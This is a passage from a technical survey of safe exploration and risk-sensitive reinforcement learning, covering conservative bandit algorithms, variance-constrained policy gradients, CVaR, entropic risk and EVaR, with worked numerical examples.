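√( (θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ) ≤ β, where V = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over the rounds used

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the data cover well and wide in the others. With probability at least 1 − δ, it contains θ* in every round. CLUCB proposes the action with the highest possible reward over all θ in the ellipsoid. It then finds the single θ in the ellipsoid that gives the lowest total reward for the proposed action and all its earlier exploratory actions. If the constraint holds for that θ, CLUCB plays the proposed action. Otherwise, it plays the baseline's action.

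Regret comes from both exploratory rounds and baseline rounds. The exploratory rounds add no more regret than the ordinary linear algorithm would, which is of order d√T·log T after T rounds. Each baseline round adds the gap between the baseline and the best action, but the number of baseline rounds has a limit that does not depend on T. This is because, after m exploratory rounds, the uncertainty about their total reward is roughly proportional to √m, while the permitted loss is proportional to m. The permitted loss eventually stays larger than the uncertainty, and the algorithm stops using the baseline.

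However, with four features, a baseline worth 0.5, α = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and the remaining constants set to 1, this limit is about 470 million baseline rounds. The algorithm needs far fewer in practice. Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 actions with four features over 40,000 rounds, using the tenth-best action as the baseline and averaging over 1,000 runs. CLUCB followed the baseline at first, then converged towards the unconstrained algorithm. It followed the baseline for longer when α was small. In the first 1,000 rounds, CLUCB never violated the constraint, while the unconstrained algorithm violated it in many rounds, especially when α was small.

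*Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (2019) applies the same constraint to an algorithm that picks several items per round, such as the products on a page. It compares the joint reward of those items with the joint reward of the baseline's set.

### Why the baseline gets played too often

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, tested a version of conservative UCB that checked the constraint exactly, using the true expected rewards. Its regret was almost the same as unconstrained UCB's, while ordinary conservative UCB's was much higher. In that test, most of the extra regret came from uncertainty about whether the constraint held.

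Garcelon and colleagues made two changes, one of them to the lower bound on past reward. Adding up a separate lower bound for each action assumes that every estimate was too high at once, although independent errors partly cancel. They instead take the total reward received and subtract a single margin for chance. If the algorithm has tried ten actions equally often, ten separate margins add up to about three times the single margin.

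When the proposed action fails the check, Conservative UCB plays the baseline, even though another action might pass and provide new information. The improved algorithm's other change is to check every action and play the one with the highest upper bound among those that pass, unless the baseline's reward is higher than that bound.

On each of 70 simulated problems with ten actions, a million rounds and α = 0.05, the new lower bound alone cut regret by at least 43%, the new rule for choosing actions by at least 12%, and both together by more than 51%. In a test that drew users from a dataset of joke ratings, the improved algorithm had less than half of CLUCB's regret. The proven regret bound improved only in its constants, so the main evidence for these changes is experimental.

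#### When the baseline is uncertain too

The usual check is also too cautious when a company doesn't know the baseline's reward exactly, because it compares the new action's lower bound with the baseline's upper bound. Suppose the two actions are the same advertisement, with a click rate between 4% and 6%, and α = 0.05. The check computes 4% − 0.95 × 6% = −1.7% and subtracts 1.7 percentage points from the budget, even though the click rate can't fall. At any rate in that range, the advertisement exceeds the constraint by at least 0.05 × 4% = 0.2 percentage points.

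Cheng's *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (September 2026) proposed bounding the difference directly, using the same θ for both actions. Petrik and colleagues' joint comparison in one simulator uses the same idea. Cheng's algorithm also re-evaluates all past decisions whenever the ellipsoid changes and keeps the higher of the old and new totals. A loss that the algorithm assumed early on, when it knew little, therefore doesn't have to reduce the budget permanently.

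The simulation had five features, 32 candidate actions per round, 20 logged observations and 200 rounds of deployment. The table shows how often each check fell back on the baseline, averaged over 256 runs.

| Check | Logs with varied actions | Logs of the baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Separate bounds, past decisions re-evaluated | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Joint bound | 19.4% | 91.8% |
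| Joint bound, past decisions re-evaluated | 0.5% | 12.1% |

With varied logs, the last method earned 6.1% more than the baseline, about the same as an unconstrained algorithm. The method using separate bounds earned 0.8% more than the baseline. None of the conservative methods violated the constraint in any run.

These effects are large, but they come from one author's simulation, in which the rewards really were linear and the algorithm knew the noise level. The algorithms with separate bounds are simplified versions of earlier published ones. Cheng discloses that ChatGPT assisted with the analysis, code and figures, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

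### Starting from a logged batch

A company with logs can include the logged decisions in V and θ̂ before the first live round, as Cheng does, instead of starting with an ellipsoid built from no data. The logs make the estimates more precise but don't increase the budget, because the constraint covers only rewards earned after deployment.

In the earlier example with one 6% alternative, 22,000 logged showings of the alternative would reduce the baseline rounds from about 54,000 to about 22,000. With 82,000 logged showings, its lower bound would start at 4.5%, and the algorithm would not need the baseline. This assumes that the click rate has not changed since the company collected the logs.

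Logs of the baseline alone help much less. Kazerouni and colleagues point out that such data may determine θ* only in the directions the baseline has tried. In Cheng's simulation, the baseline's first feature is 1 and its other four are 0, and the candidates differ from it in those four. With 20 varied observations, the initial margin for a typical candidate, relative to β, is about one-seventh as wide as with 20 baseline observations. Twenty million baseline observations would leave the margin almost as wide as 20 do. This explains why, with the joint bound alone, the algorithm still fell back on the baseline in 91.8% of rounds. The company would therefore gain more from a small amount of past randomisation than from years of unvaried logs.

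A company may have data from a safe policy but no record of the policy itself. For this case, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, propose a method that first learns an approximately safe baseline from the data and then explores around it. They prove similar guarantees if the dataset is large enough.

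### What changes when actions have lasting effects

In a bandit, a baseline round always adds to the budget, but when actions affect future states, a baseline round can reduce it. Suppose the baseline normally earns 100 clicks a day, and the retailer spends a day testing intrusive advertisements that drive some visitors away. When the retailer switches back to the baseline, it earns only 85 clicks a day until those visitors return. With α = 0.1, the required total still grows by 90 a day, so each of these baseline days reduces the budget by 5.

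*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* considers four ways to define the constraint in this setting:

- **Long-run averages.** Each policy counts at its average reward over an unlimited time. This can differ greatly from what the policy earns in a short trial that starts in a bad state.
- **Rewards actually received.** Even the optimal policy could fail this test through bad luck.
- **Expected reward over all possible runs of the algorithm.** The company sees only one run, so it can't estimate this average reliably.
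- **Expected reward of the policies actually chosen.** This takes the sequence of policies as given and averages over the luck in transitions and rewards.

The paper uses the last definition. Its algorithm, CUCRL2, chooses whole policies and runs each one for a stretch of many steps. It proposes the policy that would earn the most in the most favourable model compatible with the data. It then evaluates that policy in the least favourable compatible model and subtracts an allowance for the time the policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. The algorithm also needs a limit on the length of each stretch before it begins, so a stretch can be at most one step longer than the one before. If the total for past and proposed policies fails the constraint, the algorithm runs the baseline for the whole stretch.

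Regret grows as √T, as it does without the constraint, but the guarantee is weaker than for bandits. The number of baseline steps may also grow as √T, so running 100 times as long could take ten times as many baseline steps. The proof also requires that every policy eventually reach every state from every other, so it doesn't cover problems with irreversible mistakes, such as losing a customer for good. It is not known whether a better method could avoid these limitations. If the problem restarts after a fixed number of steps, as when each visitor is a new episode, it resembles a bandit, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

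In a simulated inventory problem, the baseline earned 0.565 per step in the long run and the best policy 0.603. CUCRL2 satisfied the constraint throughout the first 15,000 steps at every α tested, while the unconstrained algorithm often violated it. In this experiment, CUCRL2 re-evaluated its past policies with the latest data. This improves its estimates, but the regret proof does not cover it.

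### Which rewards should the constraint cover?

The cumulative constraint gives little protection once the algorithm has done well. Suppose it finds the 6% advertisement and shows it for a million views. Its budget grows to 15,000 clicks, so it could then go about 333,000 consecutive views without a click and still satisfy the constraint.

| Constraint | What must stay above the threshold | How the algorithm can still explore |
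|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | total expected reward after every round | by saving budget and spending it later |
| Checkpoints | total expected reward on set dates | by borrowing against baseline rounds it can still play |
| Per-round | expected reward in each round | by choosing actions that are already provably good enough |
| Episode-wise | expected return of the policy used in each episode | by mixing a new policy with the baseline |
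| Sample-path | total reward actually received after every round | by risking only what it has already earned |

**Checkpoints** suit a manager who reviews results once a month. If a month has 30,000 views and α = 0.1, the algorithm could show advertisements that earn nothing for the first 3,000 views and still meet the target by playing the baseline for the rest. Garcelon and colleagues prove that, when checkpoints are far enough apart, the constraint adds no extra term to the regret bound. If a review could come at any time, the algorithm has to meet the target in every round.

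**Episode-wise constraints** prevent an algorithm from saving up reward in earlier episodes to explore in later ones. Li and colleagues require the policy used in every episode to have an expected return no more than κ below the baseline's. Their algorithm, StepMix, follows the baseline with some probability at each step and an optimistic policy otherwise, and adjusts the mixture until a lower bound on its return meets the threshold. In a one-step problem with a 5% baseline and a 4.5% threshold, StepMix could show an untested advertisement to a random 10% of visitors from the first day. Conservative UCB also starts by exploring on one view in ten, so randomisation can replace saving when nothing is known about the new action.

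The stricter constraint leads to more regret in theory. Let Δ₀ be the baseline's shortfall from the best policy. The added regret is proportional to Δ₀/κ² for StepMix and to Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) for the best algorithm with a cumulative constraint. The ratio between these terms is 1 + Δ₀/κ, although Li and colleagues call the difference a small constant factor. If the baseline falls 0.2 short of the optimum and κ is 0.01, StepMix's term is 21 times as large.

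The figure for cumulative constraints matches a lower bound that Li and colleagues credit to Yang and colleagues (2022), who found a way to turn any lower bound for unconstrained learning into one for conservative learning. An example shows why this is possible. Suppose an algorithm learning over m episodes must lose at least 10√m relative to the best policy, the baseline loses Δ₀ = 0.05 per episode, and the constraint tolerates a further loss of κ = 0.05 per episode. Then 2,500 exploratory episodes lose at least 500. The baseline would have lost 125 over the same episodes, and the tolerance covers another 125. The algorithm must make up the remaining 250 with baseline episodes, each of which adds 0.05 to the budget, so it needs at least 5,000 of them.

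**Sample-path constraints** apply to the rewards actually received, not to expected rewards. Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, argue that a start-up with debts to pay needs its actual income to meet its target, so a high-probability guarantee on expected income is not enough. Their method, GenCB, works with any ordinary bandit algorithm. It explores only if the rewards already received would still meet the threshold even if the exploratory action earned nothing.

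If a deposit pays 0.5 a month and α = 0.1, an investor who uses it for nine months has 4.5. The constraint requires exactly that much after ten months, so she can take a risk in the tenth. If the risky investment then pays 1, she can take risks for two more months, even if both pay nothing. The constraint holds with certainty, and the extra loss from meeting it does not grow with time.

Even an optimal policy can miss such a target through bad luck, but GenCB avoids this problem by assuming that the baseline's reward has a known positive minimum and that no reward is negative. A deposit meets the first condition, but a single advertisement view does not, because it may earn no click. Since real investments can lose money, an investor would also have to measure returns from the worst possible loss so that none are negative.

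Du and colleagues also mention work by Khezeli and Bitar on **per-round constraints**, which require the expected reward in every round to stay above the baseline level.

### Learning from preferences

Some systems never observe a reward and only record which of two search results or language model answers a user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, October 2026) adapts the conservative constraint to such data.

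A comparison shows only the difference in quality between two items. If every item were better by the same amount, users would make the same choices, so no amount of comparison data can determine the items' absolute quality. CLUCB's check needs a lower bound on total reward, and that bound may therefore stay loose forever. Deb and colleagues show that using this check unchanged can make regret grow in proportion to time, even when the baseline's quality is known exactly.

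They instead score each item by its probability of beating the best one available, which is at most ½. After every round, the total score of the better items from the pairs shown so far must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's total. Their algorithm for linear utilities keeps a list of items that could still be the best and proposes the pair whose relative quality is most uncertain. It uses the data to compute an upper bound c on the gap between the best item's quality and the pair's average quality. The better item in the pair is then guaranteed to score at least ½ − c/4. If the baseline scores 0.4 and α = 0.1, the algorithm can show the pair without using any budget saved from earlier rounds when c is at most 0.56.

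The fallback also has to change, because comparing the baseline with itself would give a random result from which the algorithm learns nothing. The constraint counts only the better item in each pair, so any pair that includes the baseline is safe. The algorithm therefore pairs the baseline with whichever promising item would be most informative. This lets it keep learning during fallback rounds, whereas the basic version of CLUCB does not update its ellipsoid in them. The user may still see one poor item, and the constraint does not limit how poor it can be.

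The added regret again has a limit that does not grow with time. In simulations, the algorithm met the constraint in every round, while its unconstrained counterpart violated it early in nearly all settings. The basic method needs the baseline's scores, or at least bounds on them. A company could not read these directly from old logs that recorded only what the baseline showed, not how it compared with alternatives.

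## How can a policy be chosen for steady returns as well as high ones?

A conservative constraint limits how much reward a company gives up while it learns, but it doesn't control how widely returns vary. That variation matters to someone like Petrik's farmer, who has a loan to repay. Risk-sensitive methods include a preference for steady returns in the objective.

The most common measure of spread is the variance of the return R:

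Var(R) = E[R²] − ρ(π)²

There are several ways to combine it with the mean:

- **Penalised:** maximise ρ(π) − λ Var(R), where λ sets the price of variance.
- **Constrained:** maximise ρ(π) subject to Var(R) ≤ b.
- **Sharpe ratio:** maximise ρ(π) / √Var(R), the usual measure of investment funds.

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, prefer to constrain variance because people usually find it easier to set a limit on it than to choose how heavily to penalize it.

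Suppose a small firm gives a large client a free trial. Half of such clients sign a contract worth 10, and the rest pay nothing. A client who signs will also buy a support package worth 4 if the firm offers it.

| Plan | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never offer support | 0 or 10 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Offer support to clients who sign | 0 or 14 | 7 | 49 | 2.1 |

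With λ = 0.1, the firm should never offer support, although the package is a certain gain whenever a client would buy it.

### Computing the variance of a policy

Let V(s) be the expected return from state s and U(s) the expected squared return. The return from any state is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state, R = r + γR′. Squaring both sides gives

R² = r² + 2γ r R′ + γ² R′²

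Averaging over actions and next states gives a recursion that follows from work by Sobel in 1982:

U(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ E[r²] + 2γ r(s, a) Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + γ² Σ p(s′ | s, a) U(s′) ]

The variance of the return from s is U(s) − V(s)². In the example with support and γ = 1, a client who signs brings 10 and then moves to a state with V = 4 and U = 16. The expected squared return after signing is 100 + 2 × 10 × 4 + 16 = 196, which is 14². Half of all clients sign, so U at the start is 98 and the variance is 98 − 7² = 49.

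The first term must be the mean of the squared reward. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh write the square of the mean reward instead, but the two are equal only if rewards have no randomness of their own. For an advertisement with a 2% click rate and a reward of 1 per click, the mean squared reward is 0.02 and the square of the mean is 0.0004. Their algorithm is unaffected because it uses the squares of observed rewards.

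The recursion is linear in U and V, so an analyst can estimate both from sampled transitions with the usual methods for estimating V. Finding the best policy is much harder. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) develops such estimates for large state spaces, but concludes that it remains unclear how to use them to improve a policy.

### Why there is no Bellman optimality equation for variance

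Ordinary dynamic programming can work backwards because a higher expected return in a later state never lowers the expected return in an earlier one. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh point out that variance lacks this property. The variance at one state combines the average variance at the next states with the variance between their means.

Suppose a visitor moves to one of two states with equal probability. Under one policy, the first state always returns 0 and the second always returns 10, so the variance is zero in each state but 25 overall. Under another policy, each state returns 4 or 6 with equal probability, so the variance is 1 in each state and overall. An algorithm that minimised variance state by state would pick the first policy, which has 25 times the overall variance of the second.

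If rewards aren't negative, a policy with a higher mean and second moment of return in every later state also has a higher second moment in the earlier states. But this doesn't help to find a policy with a high mean and a low second moment, because that requires raising one while lowering the other.

### Variance of the whole return or of each step

Some methods control the variance of individual rewards instead of the variance of the return. For a policy with long-run average reward r̄, this per-step variance is the long-run average of (rₜ − r̄)².

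Per-step variance and the variance of the total return can differ greatly. In *Algorithms for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth compares a stream of zeros with one that alternates between 100 and −100. Both average zero, but their per-step variances are 0 and 10,000. Their undiscounted totals are equal after any even number of steps, so someone who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer the first stream.

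The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose that under one policy, a separate coin toss decides whether each of 100 visits earns a reward of 1 or −1. Under another, a single toss at the start decides the reward for all 100 visits. Each reward has a variance of 1 under both policies, so a limit on per-step variance would treat them alike. But the total reward has a variance of 100 under the first policy and 10,000 under the second.

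Per-step variance, however, is easier to optimise. It depends only on how often the policy visits each state and action, and Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh can estimate its gradient from a single trajectory. Per-step variance is better suited to a power plant that must avoid fluctuations from hour to hour than to a patient who cares about the result of a whole treatment.

### Following the gradient

In *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) looked for a locally optimal policy instead of the best policy overall. A policy gradient method represents the policy with adjustable numbers θ and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the objective.

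They consider problems that run in episodes. For one trajectory with return R, let z be the sum of the gradients of ln π(aₜ | sₜ) with respect to θ. Moving θ in the direction of z makes the actions in that trajectory more likely. The gradients of the mean and the variance are

∇ρ = E[R z]

∇Var = E[R² z] − 2ρ ∇ρ

No model is necessary, because the transition probabilities drop out of z as they do from importance weights.

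The last term contains a product of two unknown averages, ρ and ∇ρ, and a single trajectory can't give an unbiased estimate of their product. Tamar and colleagues therefore keep running estimates m of the mean and v of the variance. After each trajectory the algorithm makes three updates:

1. m ← m + f (R − m)
2. v ← v + f (R² − m² − v)
3. θ ← θ + h [ R − 2λ max(0, v − b) (R² − 2mR) ] z

The step size f shrinks more slowly than h. The policy eventually changes so slowly that m and v can keep up with it.

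Suppose m = 5, v = 25, the limit b is 20 and λ = 0.1. The bracket in the third update is then 11R − R², which equals 30 for a trajectory with return R = 5, 0 for one with R = 0, and −42 for one with R = 14. The algorithm makes the actions in the trajectory with the highest return less likely because that return is the furthest from the mean.

Tamar and colleagues prove that, for a fixed λ, θ converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of the penalised objective. This objective imposes a penalty of λ(Var − b)² when the variance exceeds the limit b, so a small excess is barely penalised. If one more unit of variance would raise the mean return by 0.1, the best policy exceeds the limit by 0.05/λ. The analyst has to raise λ in stages to bring the variance close to the limit.

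### Learning the price of variance

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh make λ adjust itself, and they cover discounted problems that never end. Their Lagrangian is

L(θ, λ) = −ρ(π) + λ ( Var(R) − b )

The algorithm adjusts θ to lower L and λ to raise it. While the variance is above b, λ rises, which increases the penalty on variance. When the variance drops below b, λ falls, but never below zero.

The gradient of the variance is difficult to estimate here. It includes the gradient of V at every state the policy might reach, and it weights those states differently from the gradient of the mean. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh avoid the formula by simulating two policies. One uses the current θ and the other uses θ + cΔ, where c is a small constant and each entry of Δ is +1 or −1 at random. The estimated slope for parameter i is

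( V(θ + cΔ) − V(θ) ) / ( c Δᵢ )

Suppose two parameters have true slopes of 3 and 1. If both entries of Δ have the same sign, the estimates are 4 and 4. If the signs differ, they are 2 and −2. Each pair is wrong, but the average is 3 and 1 because the other parameter's effect is as likely to be added as subtracted. The method needs two simulations for any number of parameters, whereas changing each parameter separately in both directions would take 20,000 simulations for 10,000 parameters.

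Using only two simulated values makes the slope estimates noisier. Dividing by c multiplies any error in those values, and with c = 0.2, independent errors in the two values produce an error about seven times as large in each slope. A larger c reduces the noise but makes the slope approximation less accurate. Some variants of the method replace the random signs with normally distributed numbers, and others also estimate the curvature of L to choose better steps.

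Three quantities change at different speeds:

- The critic, which estimates V and U as linear functions of features of the state, learns fastest.
- The actor, which is the policy itself, changes more slowly.
- The price λ changes slowest.

The proof treats each level as if the faster ones had already settled. It shows that the algorithm converges to a local saddle point, where no small change in θ lowers L and no small change in λ raises it. The final policy satisfies the variance limit as long as λ does not reach its upper limit.

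The policy meets the limit only on the critic's approximation of the variance, so the true variance may be higher than b if the features describe the states badly. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh don't prove a rate of convergence, so a company can't use the theorem to work out how close its policy is to converging after a given amount of simulation. Both this method and that of Tamar and colleagues need fresh trajectories from every policy they try, so a company with only logs would have to run each policy in a simulator built from those logs.

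### The traffic-signal experiment

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh tested their algorithms on simulated traffic signals in a 2 × 2 grid of roads, aiming to reduce both the delay to road users and its variation. Each state consisted of the queue in each lane and the time since its signal turned red, which gives about 10³² states with 20 vehicles per lane. The cost weighted queue lengths and waiting times equally, and weighted priority lanes at 0.6 and other lanes at 0.4. The main roads carried 20 times as much traffic as the side roads.

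The discount factor was 0.9 and the variance limit was 20. Each algorithm ran for 500 iterations, simulating 150 steps of each policy in every iteration. The researchers then fixed the policy and measured it in 50 new simulations.

The risk-sensitive policies had a higher average cost than their risk-neutral counterparts, and a lower variance. The number of vehicles that reached their destinations and the average wait at junctions were both close to the risk-neutral results. The variants that estimated curvature did better than the simpler ones. The paper shows the distributions of cost as charts and does not state the size of either change. (Prashanth's slides summarise one result as "higher return with lower variance", which sounds like a double improvement, but the return there is a cost.)

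The experiment shows the method can reduce variance in a problem far too large for a table. It does not test the theory closely. The proof requires the step size for λ to become negligible relative to the policy's, but after 500 iterations it was still about a fifth as large.

### Can anyone find the best policy?

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that maximising the mean return under a limit on its variance is NP-hard in some cases and strongly NP-hard in others, even when the model is known exactly.

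To see why this is difficult, suppose half of all trajectories return exactly 1,000. In the other half, the policy accepts or declines each of several offers worth various whole amounts. A policy with a mean of 1,000 and no variance exists only if some selection of the offers adds up to exactly 1,000. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the subset-sum problem, and no known algorithm solves it quickly for every list of offers.

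Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give exact and approximate algorithms whose running time grows with the size of the numbers in the problem. If the state includes the total reward so far, E[R] and E[R²] are both ordinary expected rewards, which standard methods can handle together. These algorithms can be practical when there are few possible totals. Twenty visits that each earn 0 or 1 have only 21 possible totals, while a year of revenue in cents could have billions.

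Gradient methods avoid the hardness result by seeking only a local optimum, which may be a poor one. Tamar and colleagues describe a problem with two steps, each of which earns 1 or −1 depending on the action. Always choosing the better action returns 2 with no variance. But suppose the limit on variance is 0.5, and the algorithm starts from a policy that earns 1 on the first step and −1 on the second. Raising the probability of the better second action also raises the variance, which reaches the limit when that probability is about 15% and the average return is about 0.29. Raising the probability to 100% would bring the variance back to zero, but a method that takes small steps can't get there without exceeding the limit.

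According to *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025), there is still no efficient method for balancing the mean and variance of total reward over a fixed number of steps.

### Plans that look wrong once under way

The mean-variance objective is also time-inconsistent, meaning that the plan that is best at the start may no longer be best halfway through. Under this objective, the firm's best plan at the start is never to offer support. But once the client has signed, the contract is certain and the support package would add 4 with no risk, so a manager who applied the same objective then would offer it.

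This happens because the variance depends on the gap between the return if the client signs and the return if the client doesn't. Before the trial, an extra 4 in the good case widens that gap. Once the client has signed, the bad case can no longer happen, so the gap no longer adds to the variance.

A company can commit to its original plan by letting software carry it out. The plan then has the properties the company asked for at the start, even if some individual decisions look foolish. Alternatively, the company can plan on the assumption that later managers will reconsider. In the example, this means accepting that they will offer support, which lowers the objective from 2.5 to 2.1. Neither choice is always right, but an organisation whose staff can override the policy should probably assume that they will.

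### Penalising good surprises

Variance counts returns above the mean in the same way as returns below it. An even chance of 0 or 10 can never turn out worse than a certain return of 0. But its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so its penalised value is 5 − 25λ. When λ exceeds 0.2, this value is negative and the method chooses the certain 0.

The threshold also depends on the units. If the analyst converts the returns from dollars to cents, the same preference appears at λ = 0.002. Penalising the standard deviation instead of the variance removes this dependence but makes the other problem worse for rare gains. A 1% chance of 10 has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1, so subtracting more than about a tenth of the standard deviation makes the certain 0 look better.

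The Sharpe ratio has a related fault, because a tiny return with almost no variance can have a huge ratio. In a simulated investment problem, Tamar and colleagues found that maximising the ratio led to a policy that almost never bought the riskier asset. They suggest that other measures might be more prudent.

Using variance to measure risk arguably does little harm when returns are roughly symmetric, because limiting unusually high returns then also limits unusually low ones. Returns with a long upper tail, such as sales with an occasional very large order, need a different measure.

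**Gini deviation** is a newer substitute. It is half the average distance between two independent returns from the same policy:

GD(R) = ½ E| R₁ − R₂ |

The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them, so the mean minus the Gini deviation is the expected value of the smaller of two returns. Raising any return can't lower this value, so with a penalty of λ ≤ 1, a policy that is worse in every case never scores higher. For the even chance of 0 or 10, the Gini deviation is 2.5, and the gamble's value stays positive until λ reaches 2. The Gini deviation is also in the same units as the return, and a single extreme return affects it less because it doesn't square distances. But both returns come from the same policy, so the measure still depends on the whole distribution and has no simple Bellman optimality equation either.

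### Conditional value at risk

CVaR, the mean return over the worst fraction q of outcomes, ignores good surprises. Suppose a policy returns 0 with probability 5%, 4 with probability 15% and 10 otherwise. With q = 0.1, the worst tenth consists of all the zeros and an equal share of the fours, so the CVaR is 2. (Prashanth and many others define it for losses, where the bad tail is the upper one.)

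Computing it this way requires knowing where the worst tenth ends. Rockafellar and Uryasev replaced that step with a maximisation over a threshold η:

CVaR_q(R) = max over η of { η − (1/q) E[ max(0, η − R) ] }

Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts P(R < η)/q times that amount through the second. The two effects balance where the probability of a return below η equals q, so the best η lies at the upper edge of the worst fraction q of returns. In the example, η = 4 gives 4 − (0.05 × 4)/0.1 = 2, as before, while η = 0 gives 0 and η = 10 gives −4.

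CVaR never ranks a certain 0 above a chance of 0 or 10, and it never ranks refusing a certain sale above making it. But with a small q, it may rank the options equally. In both comparisons, the worst tenth of outcomes is 0 whichever option the firm takes. A firm that also cares about the average has to include the mean in the objective or maximise the mean subject to a limit on CVaR.

#### Optimising CVaR

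For a fixed η, the gradient of the expression in the formula with respect to θ is

−(1/q) E[ max(0, η − R) z ]

An algorithm can sample trajectories, move η towards the edge of the worst fraction, and move θ along this gradient. Only trajectories that return less than η contribute to the gradient. With q = 0.05, the algorithm learns directly from only about 50 of 1,000 simulated trajectories, even if some of the other 950 show how to avoid the bad outcomes. The result is again a local optimum.

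Dynamic programming can find the best policy if the state also records y, the return still needed to reach η. This amount starts at η and becomes (y − r)/γ after each reward r. If η = 4, the first reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, the return still needed from the next state is 3.33. The shortfall at the end depends only on the final y, so for each η the problem is an ordinary MDP with a larger state. The analyst solves it for many values of η and keeps the best.

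The policy may then treat two identical customers differently because one has already bought more. Su's 2025 dissertation, *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the extra continuous variable makes such policies much more complicated to compute and use.

A common shortcut is nested CVaR, which applies CVaR to the next state's value at every step. This makes dynamic programming easy, but Su describes it as an inaccurate approximation that is hard to interpret. Suppose a customer makes 20 visits, each of which independently earns 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. The worst tenth of totals averages about 15.4, but nested CVaR with q = 0.1 is 0 because it averages only the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, where the visit earns nothing. The total is 0 only if all 20 visits earn nothing, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

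### Entropic and coherent measures

The entropic risk measure weights bad returns exponentially:

ERM_β(R) = −(1/β) ln E[ e^(−βR) ]

For small β, the entropic risk measure is approximately the mean minus β/2 times the variance. A higher return always raises it but can lower the variance-penalized score, which is the main fault of the variance penalty. With β = 0.4, which corresponds to λ = 0.2, an even chance of 0 or 10 scores about 1.69, compared with 0 under the variance penalty.

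Its main advantage is in planning. According to Su, it is the only risk measure based on the distribution of returns alone that an algorithm can apply one step at a time and still get the correct value for the whole return. With discounting, the recursion is

ERM_β(r + γR′) = ERM_β( r + γ ERM_γβ(R′) )

The outer measure covers the next step, and the inner one covers everything after it. Since β shrinks by a factor of γ at each step, the policy becomes less cautious over time. It needs to depend on the time step, but not on the rewards so far.

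The disadvantage is that β has no obvious meaning. Tamar and colleagues call the choice of such a coefficient non-intuitive. A suitable value also depends on the currency used to measure returns, and doubling every return more than doubles the deduction for risk.

A coherent measure avoids such problems. In terms of returns, it has four properties:

- A policy with higher returns in every case never scores lower.
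- Combining two risks never makes them worse than the sum of their separate scores.
- Doubling every return doubles the score.
- Adding a certain amount to every return adds that amount to the score.

CVaR is coherent. The entropic measure lacks the third property. Value at risk, the threshold at the edge of the worst fraction, lacks the second.

Su's dissertation favours the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which is coherent and can make use of the entropic measure's simple recursion:

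EVaR_q(R) = sup over β > 0 of { ERM_β(R) + (1/β) ln q }

The analyst solves the entropic problem for several values of β and keeps the best result. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same q, so it is more cautious.

| Objective | Prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 10? | Finding the best policy | Setting depends on the units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − λ × variance | if λ > 0.2 | NP-hard in general | yes |
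| Mean − λ × Gini deviation | if λ > 2 | no simple recursion | no |
| CVaR | never | needs an extra state variable | no |
| Entropic | never | step by step | yes |
| EVaR | never | a series of entropic problems | no |

CVaR is the easiest measure to explain if an organisation can describe the risk it cares about as "the worst 5% of cases". The entropic measure suits long problems where computation is the main obstacle. EVaR suits the same problems when the organisation also wants a risk setting that doesn't depend on the currency used to measure returns.

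Su also studies problems without discounting, where nested CVaR can be infinite. The dissertation gives conditions under which the entropic measure and EVaR have optimal policies that depend only on the current state, and proves that two algorithms that learn without a model converge to the optimal values. The convergence results apply in the limit of unlimited experience, so they do not show how good a policy learned from a company's existing logs would be.

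### A steady policy can still be worse than the baseline

None of these objectives guarantees anything relative to the baseline. The traffic policies, for example, had lower variance than their risk-neutral counterparts but did worse on average.

With logged data, a risk-sensitive objective can even favour actions that the company knows little about. Suppose an action leads to disaster 1% of the time. If the logs contain 50 examples of the action, there is a 61% chance that none of them ended in disaster. A simulator built from those logs would then give the action no risk of disaster, and a cautious objective would rate it above a familiar action with one recorded failure in 10,000 cases. Counterfactual risk minimisation would help here because it penalises the variance of the estimate rather than that of the return.

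#### Testing risk on held-out data

The company can add a test for risk to the test for average return. The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev makes this possible with the bounds that Thomas and colleagues developed for the mean. Any fixed η gives a value no higher than the true CVaR. Since max(0, η − R) = η − min(R, η), it follows that

CVaR_q(R) ≥ ( E[ min(R, η) ] − (1 − q) η ) / q

The analyst chooses the policy and η on the training set. On the test set, she caps each logged return at η, multiplies it by its importance weight, and computes a lower bound on the mean with the truncated method. Substituting this bound into the formula gives a lower bound on the new policy's CVaR, with the same probability of error. As before, returns must not be negative, and poor coverage makes the bound too low instead of too high.

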